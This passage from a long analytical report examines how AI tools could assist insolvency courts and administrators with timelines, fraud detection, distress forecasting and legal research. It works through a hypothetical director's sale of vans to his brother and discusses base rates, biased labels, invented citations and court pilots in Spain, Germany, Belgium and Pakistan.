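| Estimate the debts if the company had filed on time | No | No | Yes | It affects what the director pays | Judgement |
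| Decide whether the director believed the bank's promise | No | No | Yes | Yes | Judgement |
| Set the length of the disqualification | Partly | Only the range, 2 to 15 years | Yes | Yes | Judgement |

Some of these answers are debatable. For example, valuing an ordinary five-year-old van is close to mechanical, because dealers publish prices for the model and mileage. The task takes more judgement if the director says the gearbox is damaged and no document records the damage.

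"Judgement" in the last column means that reasonable people could look at the same material and disagree, so somebody has to decide and give reasons. A program can still help, for example by collecting the emails that bear on the bank's promise or by arguing both sides.

### When did the insolvency begin?

Deciding when the insolvency began is the task in the table most easily mistaken for a mechanical one, because software can display the answer as a single day. Several other results depend on that date, including the length of the delay, the growth in debt during it and any finding about the director's state of mind when he sold the vans.

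Suppose the building-supplies company stopped paying its suppliers on 1 March and filed on 1 December. On 1 March, it had 60,000 euros of invoices due and 15,000 in the bank, and a builder owed it 50,000. If the builder was about to pay, the company would soon have 65,000 to cover the 60,000 due, and it was short of cash only for a few weeks. If the builder was already failing and the debt was worth only 10,000, the company was 35,000 short and had no obvious way to raise it.

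The builder collapsed on 1 June. The bank had talked of new credit since the spring but refused it on 1 September. So a court could reasonably treat any of at least three dates as the day the director knew or should have known. In the last column, the debts are assumed to have grown by 20,000 euros a month.

| Starting date | Why a court might choose it | Deadline | Delay | Added debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
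| 1 March | He should have seen that the builder would not pay | 1 May | 7 months | 140,000 euros |
| 1 June | The builder's collapse removed the doubt | 1 August | 4 months | 80,000 euros |
| 1 September | He reasonably relied on the bank until it refused | 1 November | 1 month | 20,000 euros |

The arithmetic is simple in every row. The choice between the rows depends on what the builder's debt was worth in March and how seriously a sensible director would have taken the bank. That choice changes the damage from late filing by a factor of seven.

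Valuations matter even more where the law compares everything a debtor owns with everything it owes, as American law on voidable transfers does, using a fair valuation of the assets. Stock with a book value of 200,000 euros might bring in 180,000 over a year of normal trading and 90,000 in a hurried sale. A company with debts of 250,000 and other assets of 100,000 is solvent if its stock is valued at 180,000 and insolvent if it is valued at 90,000.

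A program can help a lot by calculating all three rows and showing the assumption behind each. If it prints "insolvent since 1 March", it has selected one of the explanations, and a busy administrator may copy the date into the report.

### Systems at the mechanical end

Since January 2023, debtors and creditors in Spain's separate track for very small firms have used standard electronic forms for their applications and other communications to the court. The forms collect facts in a fixed order, so software can easily find missing documents and add up debts, but the forms do not classify the insolvency. Entering an uncertain fact in a form also doesn't make it certain. If a form had a box for the date on which the debtor became insolvent, the builders' merchant could enter any of the three dates above, and the court would receive it in the same format.

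Royal Decree-law 6/2023, a Spanish law on digital justice in force since early 2024, distinguishes between automated and assisted court acts. In an automated act, a computer system completes a procedural step without a human taking part in the individual case. The law allows this for simple steps that need no legal interpretation, such as numbering the pages of a file, producing copies and certificates, archiving a closed case and declaring a judgment final. In an assisted act, the system produces all or part of a draft that may support a decision. The draft has no legal force until the judge or other competent official validates it. The system may produce a draft only if that person wants one, and they must be free to change all of it.

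The line about legal interpretation is close to the test of whether a rule fixes the outcome. Most of the examples pass all four tests easily. Declaring a judgment final, which confirms that nobody can appeal any longer, is less clear-cut. The dates are in the file and the rule is clear, but a director who never received the judgment has a good explanation for missing the deadline. Automating this step is probably still sensible, provided that the director can get a human to look at the delivery record.

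A classification judgment clearly falls in the assisted category, where the judge validates a draft. The law does not say how carefully the judge must read the draft first, so the category alone does not guarantee that anyone has considered the director's explanation.

Estonia has a reputation for going further, but in 2022 its Ministry of Justice denied that it was developing a "robot judge" for small claims, a plan that press reports had described in 2019. The country has a fast electronic procedure for payment claims. A creditor files online, and the court sends the debtor a proposal to pay. If the debtor neither pays nor objects, the court issues a payment order. An objection takes the claim out of the fast procedure. This applies the test on explanations well, because debtors show which claims are contestable by objecting, so nobody has to predict it. Its weakness is that people also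 stay silent because they are ill, frightened or confused, as a director facing a finding of fraud may be.

Germany's experiments mostly concern air passengers' claims. Under EU law, a cancelled flight or a delay of more than three hours can entitle a passenger to 250, 400 or 600 euros, depending on the distance. The distance and the delay are recorded facts and the rule fixes the sum, but the airline can avoid paying by proving extraordinary circumstances such as a storm. Deutschlandfunk's *53.000 Klagen von Passagieren gegen Fluglinien im ersten Halbjahr* (2026) counts 53,150 of these claims in six months at the courts near the twenty largest airports.

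The Frankfurt district court tried out a tool called FraUKe, built by IBM, on such cases. *KI-basierte Massenverarbeitung in der Justiz* (Metz, 2024), an IBM presentation, says that the tool extracts the flight details from the parties' written submissions. It then uses these details and the operative part of the ruling to suggest passages of standard text, and fills in the details. The judge can then finish the document with a few changes.

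FraUKe was a demonstrator, and the project is now complete, according to a 2026 policy paper by the presidents of Germany's higher regional courts (Präsidentinnen und Präsidenten der Oberlandesgerichte, *Grundlagenpapier KI 2026*). In June 2025, the government of Hesse told the state parliament that the state's justice system had no AI application in regular use (Hessische Landesregierung, *KI in Hessen*). The government was preparing a pilot of a successor to FraUKe and still working out how to run it on the state's own computers.

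The same survey covers tools in other German courts. Judges in Karlsruhe and Stuttgart use an assistant called OLGA in mass claims over diesel cars, and a pilot in the Bavarian town of Erding drafts judgments for selected types of passenger claim. A court near Berlin's airport has used a program called Kai since February 2025. Passenger claims make up 93% of its civil cases, according to Berliner Abendblatt's *Erneut deutlich mehr Klagen von Fluggästen in Brandenburg*. The court's spokesman said that Kai finds information faster but does not replace the judges' duty to check.

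In September 2026 the German judges' association still complained, according to Deutschlandfunk, that the courts had no mature application for air passenger claims. Current models are well able to extract a flight number and choose a paragraph, so the difficulty of the task doesn't explain the delay. Hesse's state government cites data protection, security and uncertainty about how to apply new EU rules, while the presidents of the higher regional courts complain of separate, partly duplicated projects in each state. Since even a tool for flight-delay claims is taking this long, courts are unlikely to have a reliable one for insolvency cases soon, however capable the models are.

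### Can the pieces settle the judgement?

The main objection to separating mechanical tasks from those that need judgement is that automating the mechanical ones can settle the question of intent before the judge considers it. Each task looks harmless on its own, so nobody objects to automating it, but the combined results suggest an answer to the judge.

The presidents of the higher regional courts (Oberlandesgerichte) accept AI for finding and organising information, but reject it where it starts to prejudge the case, for example by assessing evidence, applying an evaluative legal term to the facts or exercising discretion. They are also wary of drafts that propose a decision, because a draft may anchor the judge's thinking even if the judge formally decides.

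In the building-supplies case, a program might produce this list: filing seven months late, one year's accounts missing, buyer related to the director, price 36% of book value. Every item is accurate, at least if 1 March is the right starting date, and together they look like fraud. The program found these items because they were in registers and ledgers. It could not find the phone call from the bank or the gearbox, because neither left a record. Evidence against a director tends to be on paper, but much of the evidence in his favour has to come from what he says. A list of recorded facts can therefore be biased against him even if every item is correct.

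Fuller's criticism of Hart deepens the objection. Fuller argued that interpreting a rule requires understanding its whole purpose, not just the meaning of individual words. Someone who settles "late", "relative" and "low price" one at a time may similarly never consider whether the man was hiding vans from his creditors or trying to pay fourteen people on Friday.

One reply is that the law already splits the judgement into parts. The Spanish legislature made late filing and missing accounts separate grounds long before language models existed, and administrators have always worked from checklists. A judge who forms an overall impression of a director also relies on such parts, but nobody else can see or correct them. If the delay appears as a separate figure, the director's lawyer can point out that it depends on a starting date of 1 March. Smaller parts are also quicker to check, which eases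 Vos's problem of the judge who needs weeks to verify what a machine wrote in minutes.

The reply is convincing for the calculations, but much less so for the choice of what to calculate. Deciding to list a family connection but not a verbal promise is a judgement, and often a software supplier will have made it years before the case. A score that adds up the items makes this worse, because it gives them weights that no legislature chose. It would be better for the program to leave out any total, give a range where the inputs are disputed, and list the open points next to the facts. Under "late filing", for instance, it could note that the director says a bank promised credit and that nobody has yet asked the bank.

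These precautions matter most in the administrator's office. A list that makes the director look guilty at least leads to a hearing, where he can answer it. If the list shows nothing suspicious because the program did not search for the right things, the administrator may propose classifying the insolvency as "fortuitous", and the case may close without a hearing.

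## What can AI show from accounts and patterns of behaviour?

A failed company leaves behind ledgers, bank statements, contracts and years of email. An administrator with limited time reads a sample, while software can go through all of it in an afternoon. The software reports a mismatch between two records, the route money took, an anomaly score, a resemblance to past cases or a passage in an email. These outputs mean different things, and none is a finding of intent.

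### Matching records and following money

Reconciliation compares the company's own ledger with the bank's records. A program pairs each ledger entry with a bank transaction of the same amount and a nearby date, then lists whatever it could not pair. In the building-supplies case, the ledger might record 40,000 euros from the director's brother on 20 October while the bank statement shows only 25,000. The program would report the 15,000 euro difference, but somebody would have to ask the brother whether he paid the rest in cash, paid it late or never paid it.

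Tracing follows money after it arrives. Suppose the full 40,000 euros from the vans reached an account that already held 12,000. The company then paid 30,000 in wages and, a day later, 15,000 to repay a loan from the director. How much of that 15,000 came from the vans depends on the tracing convention. If the oldest money leaves the account first, all of it did. If the newest leaves first, 10,000 did, and if every payment draws on both sums in proportion, about 11,500 did. Someone has to choose the convention, and the program should show which one it used. Under all three, at least 18,000 euros of the van money paid wages, which partly supports the director's story, though the repayment to himself may now look worse than the sale.

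To trace transfers to related parties, a program also needs data on who is related. Company registers list directors and addresses, but not family relationships. A program can infer possible relationships from shared surnames, addresses or phone numbers. Surnames help in Spain, where full siblings normally have the same two, but many unrelated people also share common pairs such as García López.

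Links between companies can reveal schemes that no single set of books would show. *GOTCHA! Network-Based Fraud Detection for Social Security Fraud* describes a search for companies that went bankrupt on purpose to avoid paying social security contributions. The method connects companies through the resources they share and spreads a suspicion score from known frauds to the companies linked to them, giving older frauds less weight. Adding this information to a baseline detected up to 55% more fraudsters over time. According to the Australian tax office's page *Phoenix Taskforce*, Australian agencies use data matching to find people suspected of "phoenix" activity, which means abandoning a company with its debts and carrying on the business through a new one.

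A score that spreads along links will also reach people who did nothing wrong. For example, a new firm may hire a bankrupt company's drivers and rent its warehouse only because both were available.

### Unusual entries

Anomaly detection scores each transaction by how far it departs from a comparison group. Nobody has to specify what fraud looks like, which is useful when a scheme is new. But a high score means only that a transaction is unusual, and the score depends heavily on the comparison group. The sale of all the company's vans in one day at 36% of book value would probably get the highest score in the ledger when compared with the company's previous five years, but it might not stand out at all when compared with the last two months of other insolvent companies, many of which are also selling vehicles for quick cash.

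The method can also miss fraud carried out steadily over a long time. If a director has paid a cousin 3,000 euros a month for six years for advice the cousin never gave, the payments may not stand out because they are so regular.

### Classifiers trained on past cases

A classifier learns from past cases that people have labelled, then scores new cases by how closely they resemble those. Most recent research on such classifiers uses listed American companies, because their accounts are public and a regulator has investigated some of them. The resulting error rates are only a rough guide to how well a classifier would work on a small firm, such as a builders' merchant with fourteen employees.

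*Focused PU learning from imbalanced data* (Zavitsanos and Paliouras, 2026) tested several methods on 47,086 annual reports from 2000 to 2014. About 1% contained a misstatement, which could be a lie or an honest accounting error. For each test year, the methods were trained on reports from the three years before it. They were then scored on R-precision. If 40 of a year's 4,000 reports are misstated, R-precision is the share of real misstatements among the 40 reports that a method ranks highest. The best method scored 19.95%, against 5.73% for an established older one. In this example, the best method would find about 8 of the 40 misstated reports and raise 32 false alarms.

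An auditor who picked 40 reports at random would usually find one case or none, so the list is useful to an auditor who has time to check 40. But being on the list is weak evidence against any particular company.

Overall accuracy would hide all this, since a program that cleared every report would be right 99% of the time. Bankruptcy prediction has the same problem because failures are rare, as *Comparative Evaluation of Machine Learning Approaches for Minority-Class Financial Distress Prediction* (2026) and *Bankruptcy Prediction via Hybrid Resampling and Stacking Ensemble Techniques* (2026) both point out. Anyone offered a "95% accurate" tool also needs to know how many of its flags were right and how many cases it missed.

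Researchers have also looked for warning signs in what managers say. In *Do Earnings Calls Help Predict Financial Restatements?*, Efe, Sapra and Ahmed (2026) took 109 calls with analysts that came before a company corrected its accounts, and matched each with two calls from similar companies. They measured how often a model ranked the call that preceded a correction above its matches, where guessing would score 0.5. A model that used the words of the call scored 0.628. A model that used only public facts such as size, losses and late filings scored 0.651. Combining the two brought no detectable gain, though the sample is too small to rule out a useful one. Most such corrections fix errors, and the researchers warn against treating the predictions as evidence of wrongdoing.

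*AuditFraudBench* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing whether AI can detect deliberate deception, using 84 enforcement cases brought by the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Given a description of the misconduct, the language model GPT-5.5 chose the correct fraud category out of five in 52% of cases. Given only management's published explanation of the company's results, it recognised 4% of the misleading passages. The best model tested recognised 24.5%.

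The second result is weaker evidence against the models than it seems. Many of the passages misled readers by leaving things out, and the models did not see the corrected accounts, so a human reader with the same text might have missed the problem too. Stronger models have also appeared since. A bigger limitation is that every passage in the test was misleading, so the test cannot show how often a model would accuse an honest company, the error a director has most reason to fear.

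### Searching email for what a director knew

Language models are probably more useful for finding evidence than for scoring it. A keyword search for "insolvent" misses a bookkeeper's message that "we won't get past the summer". A language model can search by meaning, list the messages in date order and link each entry to the original.

For the builders' merchant, such a search might find a message of 12 March in which the bookkeeper warned the director that the builder who owed 50,000 euros would not pay. This would help the administrator because it suggests that the director had reason to foresee the insolvency before the builder collapsed in June. But the message shows only that the bookkeeper sent the warning. The director may not have opened it, or he may have phoned the builder that afternoon and received a convincing promise of payment.

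The wording of the instruction also affects which documents the model selects. "Find evidence that he knew" will produce a different set from the same mailbox than "find everything that bears on what he expected". The second instruction is fairer, but somebody should still read the originals before the administrator quotes them.

### The Antwerp pilot

A project in Antwerp has tested this kind of scoring with a commercial court. Every Belgian commercial court has at least one Chamber for Companies in Difficulties, which tries to find distressed companies early and persuade them to act. The chamber also refers companies with no prospect of recovery for bankruptcy proceedings.

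The judges find companies through KNICLI, a central database of red flags. It covers unpaid tax, VAT and social security contributions, seizures of assets, late or missing annual accounts, court rulings that end a commercial lease, staff numbers, and a financial health score from the central bank. There are far too many flagged companies to investigate, so the judges choose by hand. Arno and De Mulder attended one chamber's meetings and found that it sorted the companies each month by an arbitrarily selected flag and took as many as it had time for (*Introduction of artificial intelligence in Belgian court*). Whether a company with large tax debts got attention could therefore depend on the month.

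*Leveraging Artificial Intelligence as a Decision Support System in Belgian Commercial Courts* (Van Ruymbeke, Audenaert and colleagues, 2026) describes the prototype. Between March 2023 and February 2024, KNICLI held 36,320 entries on 9,657 companies in the Antwerp area. The researchers also had 2,869 of the chamber's decisions. The paper counts 1,741 companies with decisions, while Baeck and Van Ruymbeke write that 610 were selected for investigation. The researchers matched 1,843 decisions to the latest earlier entry on the same company, so the model was given only information that existed when the judges decided. In about 28% of these decisions the judges closed the file, in 46% they called for more investigation, and in 26% they referred the company for bankruptcy.

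The model is of a type called XGBoost, which adds up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. It learned only from closures and referrals, because an investigation is not a final outcome. The researchers kept all decisions about any one company on the same side of the split between training and testing, so the model could not score well by recognising a company. The test gave these results:

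| What the chamber did | Model predicted bankruptcy referral | Model predicted closure |
|---|---|---|
| Referred the company for bankruptcy | 53 | 45 |
| Investigated, and decided on bankruptcy later | 31 | 29 |
| Investigated, with no bankruptcy so far | 23 | 43 |
| Closed the file | 41 | 62 |

The model predicted a referral for 148 companies, and 84 of them (57%) eventually had one. That prediction adds little, since 48% of the whole test group had a referral. The model did better among the highest-scoring tenth, where about 24 of 32 companies (75%) had one. However, those 24 made up only 15% of all referrals, so a chamber that looked only at this group would miss the other 85%. The researchers expect better results once they add data from annual accounts.

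The tool ranks companies for attention. Baeck and Arno write in *Building an AI-tool for the detection of financially distressed companies* that if a judge acts on a high rank, the chamber opens a confidential file and usually invites the company to a closed meeting. The chamber may then ask for more information, appoint a judge to investigate, or advise a reorganisation. If the company seems bankrupt, the chamber notifies the public prosecutor, who may bring a case. The judges can ignore the ranking at every step. The tool was not yet ready for use when Baeck and Van Ruymbeke described it.

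The ranking also does not indicate fault. A referral means that recovery looks unlikely, whether the owner stole the money or lost a big customer, and the model had no labels to distinguish the two. An error at the top of the list therefore puts a healthy company through a meeting and some worry. An error lower down may do more harm, because the court never contacts a company that could have survived with early help.

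So far, the model ranks only companies that the chamber had already picked. The eventual aim is to select from the whole database, which will be harder because the training data contain no information about companies that the judges overlooked. The researchers are considering adding general bankruptcy data to fill this gap.

### How many flags are right?

A court finding fraud in this way would have to consider the base rate, the share of all cases that involve fraud. Suppose 50 of 1,000 insolvencies involve fraud, and a tool catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. It flags 45 cases with fraud and 95 without. About 32% of those 140 flags are correct, although the tool classifies 90% of the cases in each group correctly.

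For a base rate *p*, a detection rate *d* and a false alarm rate *f*, the share of flags that are right is *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*). With *d* at 90% and *f* at 10%, a change in the base rate alone has a large effect:

| Insolvencies with fraud | Guilty cases flagged, per 1,000 | Innocent cases flagged, per 1,000 | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 99 | 8% |
| 5% | 45 | 95 | 32% |
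| 30.1% | 271 | 70 | 79% |

The last row uses a real figure. According to a government letter in Officiële bekendmakingen, trustees thought that creditors had certainly or probably suffered criminal or otherwise unlawful harm in 30.1% of the Dutch bankruptcies that closed in 2015. The total for 2010 was 24%, half of it "certain" and half "probable", according to *Faillissementen* (2011) from CBS, the national statistics office. This category is wider than fraud and rests on the trustees' opinions. Still, it shows that the base rate could be anywhere from low to quite high depending on what one counts, and that must be settled before anyone can judge the value of a flag.

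If 5% of cases involve fraud, a flag raises the probability of fraud to 32%. That is a good reason to examine the company's books, but not to rule against the director, because the court would be wrong about two times in three.

A second tool with the same error rates would help if its mistakes were independent of the first tool's. It would also flag about 40 of the 45 guilty cases and 10 of the 95 innocent ones, so roughly 81% of the double flags would be right. But the mistakes are unlikely to be independent. A company that is running out of money tends to pay late, file late and sell assets cheaply at the same time, so an innocent director who triggers one flag will often trigger the next. In the worst case, the second tool would flag the same 140 companies and add no information.

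### Where the labels come from

All these error rates depend on knowing which cases were fraudulent. In practice, the labels record which cases somebody investigated and which ended in a finding, so a company that nobody investigated enters the training data as innocent.

Zavitsanos and Paliouras measured part of this problem. Misstatements often come to light years later, so they hid the label of every misstated report that had not been corrected by the test year, which removed about 40% of the known misstatement labels from the training data. Their method treats the remaining reports as unlabelled instead of honest. This improved R-precision from 17.63%, for the best earlier system, to the 19.95% above, but the method cannot recover frauds that nobody discovered.

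Labels for small insolvent companies are likely to be worse. Dutch trustees are legally tasked with reporting fraud but lack funding for it and doubt that anyone will follow up their reports, according to VBK's *Wetten om faillissementsfraude terug te dringen blijken niet effectief* (2023), a note on an official evaluation. In Spain, most cases have too few assets to pay for an administrator, so there is usually no report on fault to learn from.

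A Spanish ruling of "culpable" is also a poor label for fraud, since it can rest on gross negligence or an unexplained late filing. A classifier trained on such rulings could become very good at detecting missing accounts and late filings, but it would be poor at detecting dishonesty. Its supplier could still truthfully advertise that it predicts culpable insolvencies.

Using the tool then makes the labels worse. If administrators look hardest at the companies it flags, they will find most of their new cases there, and the data used to train the next version will seem to confirm the earlier flags. An office can limit this by also investigating a random sample of unflagged companies. This costs money, but it is the only way to find out what the tool misses.

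### One sale, three explanations

Even with better labels, one pattern can fit several states of mind. In the van sale, reconciliation would confirm the 40,000 euros, tracing would identify the brother and the wages, anomaly detection would flag the price, and a classifier would flag the sale as similar to others that often appear in culpable cases.

The director may have sold the vans to keep them in the family and away from the suppliers. He may have panicked because wages were due in two days and called the only person he knew who had cash. Or he may have been trying to keep the business going until a new customer paid. The ledger would show the same buyer, date and price in all three cases. Evidence helps to choose between explanations only if it is more likely under one than another, and these entries are not much more likely under fraud than under panic.

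The next step is to look for facts that would distinguish between the explanations. If he was hiding assets, the vans may have gone on delivering the company's cement, or the brother may have sold them back to a new company with the same director. If he panicked, there may be a series of calls and messages over two days and no sign of any other buyer. If he was trying to rescue the company, there should be some trace of a plan, such as a quotation from a dealer or an order from the new customer. A program can search for all of this evidence, and it should search as thoroughly for signs of an innocent explanation as for signs of a guilty one.

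Even then, the explanations can overlap. A man who transfers vans to his brother in a panic may also be glad that his brother is getting them. The accounts will not show how much that mattered to him, and a judge who has heard both brothers may still be unsure.

### Was the failure foreseeable?

These methods may be most useful for testing whether a reasonable director could have seen the insolvency coming. They may help to counter hindsight bias because, although the judge knows that the company failed, an expert can limit a distress model to data that existed on a certain date. The model can then estimate how many companies in that position went on to fail.

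Florio (2023), in *Límites y posibilidades del uso de algoritmos*, proposes something similar for crimes of negligence. The court would treat the algorithm's output like expert evidence on whether a harm was foreseeable. The judge could disagree with it but would have to give reasons either way. Florio prefers simple formulas with factors and weights chosen openly before the event, because both sides can check them. He argues against training on earlier judgments because they contain the hindsight that the tool is supposed to correct. He thinks such a tool would work better for classes of events than for one event in all its detail.

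Insolvency suits this proposal fairly well, because lenders have predicted it for decades. The Altman Z-score combines accounting ratios, such as working capital relative to total assets, into one number. According to *Insolvency Prediction Techniques for Debtors*, on the blog justthevibe, a score above 3 indicates good financial health and a score below 1.81 indicates a high risk of insolvency. Altman published his formula in 1968, so the collapse of a builders' merchant today cannot have influenced its weights. But he fitted it to manufacturing companies, so a court would want a version for small merchants.

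Suppose an expert runs such a model on the building-supplies company for each of the three dates when its insolvency might have begun. The model puts the chance of failure within a year at 30% on 1 March, 65% on 1 June and 90% on 1 September (invented figures). The March figure supports the director's claim that he faced a temporary shortage then, since seven in ten similar companies survived. The June figure makes it harder for him to defend his conduct in the months after the builder collapsed. The results would also give a judge who had thought the failure obvious from the first unpaid invoice a reason to reconsider.

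This works only if the model uses no later information, so the expert has to exclude accounts that the company corrected afterwards and train the model on companies whose outcomes were known before 1 March. This is particularly difficult with language models. Efe and colleagues removed the names of companies and people from their transcripts, but a model still identified the company in 66% of them. Given only the company's name and the date, it predicted corrections almost as well as with the full transcript. The model was released after the events, so its training data may have included the outcomes. A small local merchant is less well known, but the local press may still have reported its collapse. A plain formula with a recorded date for every input is safer.

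The analysis should also specify to whom information was "available at the time". The company had not filed one year's accounts, so a model that used only the public register would have older figures than the director had in his office. If the aim is to judge him, the model should use what was in his books and inbox on that day.

A forecast cannot show that the director looked at the figures or understood them, or why the vans went to the brother. It also cannot establish what level of risk obliged the director to act. The test in Spanish law is whether he knew or should have known that the company was already insolvent, and no statute sets a percentage for that. The model doesn't take the bank's phone call into account unless somebody enters it, and the call might have justified waiting at 65% or made no difference at 30%.

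The choice of model can also influence the result. An administrator who tries five models and reports only the most pessimistic forecast reintroduces hindsight. The judge could prevent this by having both sides agree on the model and the dates before anyone runs it.

Florio admits that nobody yet knows how much such forecasts would reduce hindsight bias in real judgments. He hopes judges would listen to a machine's warning because it seems objective, even though warnings from people often fail. But for the same reason, they may accept its forecast too readily. He prefers to improve human judgement first, for example with a checklist of common biases for judges to go through before deciding. A checklist is cheaper, and a court could combine it with a forecast in the few cases where most of the money at stake depends on when the insolvency began.

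Widespread use of these models could also change what the law expects of directors. If any small company can run a distress model for a few euros a month, a court may come to think that a careful director would have done so. The justthevibe article raises this question but doesn't settle it. For the builders' merchant, the 65% warning he could have obtained in June but never asked for would then be evidence of what he should have known.

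## What can AI contribute to legal research and drafting?

After working out what happened at a company, an administrator needs to find out how courts have treated similar conduct. In the building-supplies case, the administrator will look for judgments against directors who sold assets cheaply to relatives, while the director's lawyer will look for ones that accepted an explanation like the director's. Language models can find such judgments, compare them with the case and draft arguments for either side.

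### How a tool finds and compares precedents

Many legal research tools use retrieval-augmented generation. A search engine first selects passages from a collection of legal documents, and a language model then writes an answer based on them. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) built and tested JudgeGPT, one such assistant for Pakistani trial judges. Its collection contains 128,292 judicial opinions and 943 statutes, cut into overlapping passages of about 1,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). When a judge types a question, the software turns it into search terms, ranks the passages by how well their words match those terms, and adds the ten best to the question. A model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family then writes an answer with footnotes that link to the passages.

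Other tools search by meaning, as in the search of the director's email. They turn each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. A question about the vans could then also bring up a judgment about a lorry that a director sold to his wife.

The model can then set out who bought the assets in each case, at what price, where the money went and what the court decided. This saves a lot of reading, but the comparison depends on which passages it draws on. One passage might contain an administrator's allegation of fraud, while the court's reasons for rejecting it come six pages later.

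### Invented citations and misused ones

In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) asked eight generations of ChatGPT models to draft legal documents from the same 92 prompts, then checked more than 8,000 case citations. They counted a citation as invented if the case did not exist or if its name and reference belonged to different cases. The rate was about 25% for GPT-3.5 models, fell to 1.23% for a GPT-4o model from mid-2024 and rose again to 6.57% for GPT-5.1. At GPT-5.1's rate, a document with ten citations has about an even chance of containing at least one invented case, if the errors are independent. GPT-5.1 is now a year old, so current models may do better. But newer models in the test also cited more cases per document and chose less well-known ones, which take longer to check.

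A research tool can catch most invented cases by looking up each reference, but a real case cited for a point it does not support is harder to catch. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) cites a public tracker that listed 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations by October 2026. In 933 of them, someone had cited a real authority for something it does not support.

AI can also help check citations. In the citation study, GPT-5 with search tools found 84.4% of the errors researchers had planted in legal briefs. However, its overall score implies that about three in five of its warnings were about correct citations. A lawyer still has to open the judgments, but the warnings help decide which to open first.

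### Missed later rulings

A judgment can be real and accurately quoted but out of date. Spain's legislature, for example, changed directors' liability for the shortfall in 2014, so a tool that finds a judgment from 2012 may present a rule that no longer applies.

Language models have trouble identifying when a court has overruled an earlier decision. *Do LLMs Truly Understand When a Precedent Is Overruled?* (2025) tested whether models could name the overruled case after reading a long opinion. Some models named only one of several overruled cases, or chose a case that the opinion merely mentioned. Others named a case that was not in the opinion.

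*Validate Your Authority* (2026) found that leading models showed promise in classifying how later courts had treated a precedent. But one model classified a precedent as narrowed when the later court had only corrected a claimant's exaggerated reading of it. An administrator who relied on that answer might drop a valid authority.

### Similar words, different facts

Demir tested how models answer when the correct holding is missing from the options. Each of 5,314 items contained a passage from a US court opinion that cited another case, and the model had to choose what the cited case had held. In 1,670 items, Demir replaced the correct holding with a similarly worded one from a different case, so the right answer was "none of these". Six generative models still chose a holding in 38% to 86% of those items.

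These were mostly cheap models, with little reasoning and no search, so the best current systems would probably do better. Demir also cut wrong citations from 18.4% to 9.4% of items by accepting the strongest generative model's answer only if a second model agreed. This made more work for people, because the share of items sent for review even though the correct holding was present rose from 3.0% to 12.7%.

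A search for cases like the van sale would probably rank the Nartex judgment highly, because both cases involve a director, a company asset and the word "fraudulently". But the Nartex director paid off his own debt, while much of the money from the van sale paid wages. A model that summarises Nartex as "a director who disposes of company assets before insolvency acts fraudulently" leaves out that he paid his own debt, a fact that could decide the van case. The user can reduce this risk by also asking how the cases differ and by asking for judgments that went the other way.

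### How often are the answers right?

Legal AI has no single error rate because, as *From Process to Evidence* (2026) points out, studies test different tasks and particular versions of tools. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026) tested tools that survey the statutes of many US states. Westlaw's AI tool was right 58% of the time and Lexis+ AI 64%, while a custom research tool scored 83%. Many of the custom tool's apparent errors were actually omissions by the government lawyers who had compiled the reference answers, and correcting for these raised its score to 92%. The tools' remaining errors included misread exceptions. Such mistakes would matter a great deal under a law that treats missing accounts differently depending on whether the company kept any books.

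Human researchers make mistakes too. Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) compared four AI products with lawyers on 200 US legal research questions. One of the products, Alexi, scored 80% for accuracy and the lawyers scored 71%, according to a press release from Alexi's vendor on Business Wire. The four products, which included ChatGPT, scored within four points of each other, according to LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025).

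*Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested thirteen frontier models on 413 expert questions and found that, across models, more searching and higher cost did not predict higher accuracy. An answer counted as correct only if it met every required criterion and its citations passed a check.

### The JudgeGPT trial

These tests measure answers, but a court also needs to know what happens when judges use a tool in their daily work. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges from 118 district courts in Pakistan to three groups. Before the experiment, only about a quarter of the judges were familiar with language models.

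| Group | Judges | Extra logins per judge | Extra prompts per judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeGPT and targeted training | 1,197 | 56 | 212 |
| JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law | 180 | 10 | 25 |
| The general course only | 182 | Comparison group | Comparison group |

The targeted training consisted of six 90-minute evening lectures with practical assignments. Judges practised research, summarising and drafting, and learned to check the tool's answers against the sources. The table suggests that access alone achieves little, since judges without this training soon used the tool much less.

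Legal research, improving text and generating text were the most common tasks. In nearly 60% of prompts, judges asked for information, such as an explanation of a legal concept or a procedure. In about a fifth, the judge had already settled the result and wanted help writing it up. In another fifth, the judge asked the model for something closer to the decision, such as an assessment of the right outcome, the reasoning, or an order written without much input from the judge.

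Targeted training led judges to use AI more for improving and summarising text and less for open legal questions, where invented answers are more likely and harder to check. It also seems to have encouraged them to decide first and then have the model write up the decision. That order suits a finding of intent, because the judge has to form a view of the director before reading a fluent draft about him.

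The researchers compared output across districts with different shares of judges who had received JudgeGPT and targeted training in March 2024. A district at the median share, about 20%, resolved 1,848 more cases that year, 6.3% more than the average. The judges did not report longer hours or heavier workloads.

This is encouraging, but the effect looks surprisingly large. If a fifth of the judges produced the whole gain and had average caseloads, each resolved nearly a third more cases while logging into the tool about three times a fortnight. The lottery assigned individual judges, whereas a district's share of trained judges also depended on how many had volunteered there. Although the districts looked similar beforehand, other differences may explain part of the gain.

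The researchers also checked whether the quality of the judges' opinions had fallen. Judges submitted opinions from before and after the training, and an AI model compared pairs by the same judge for clarity, presentation of the facts and legal reasoning. It rated the later opinion higher in about 59% of comparisons for judges with JudgeGPT and targeted training, against 42% in the comparison group. The pooled assessments of two Pakistani lawyers matched the model's choices 70.6% of the time, and the lawyers agreed with each other 73.0% of the time. This part covered only 259 judges, so the improvement is uncertain, but there was no clear sign that the writing had become worse.

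Appeals averaged about 19 per 1,000 resolved cases, and that rate fell by only about 0.15 when the share of trained judges rose by 20 percentage points.

### Why appeal rates are a weak test

The appeal rate is a reasonable first check for careless work, but a poor measure of whether judges were right about what someone intended. Most of the cases in the trial did not depend on a disputed state of mind, so a few extra errors about intent would hardly change the overall rate. Mehmood and colleagues could see whether somebody appealed, but not yet how often higher courts reversed a decision, because appeals in Pakistan can take years.

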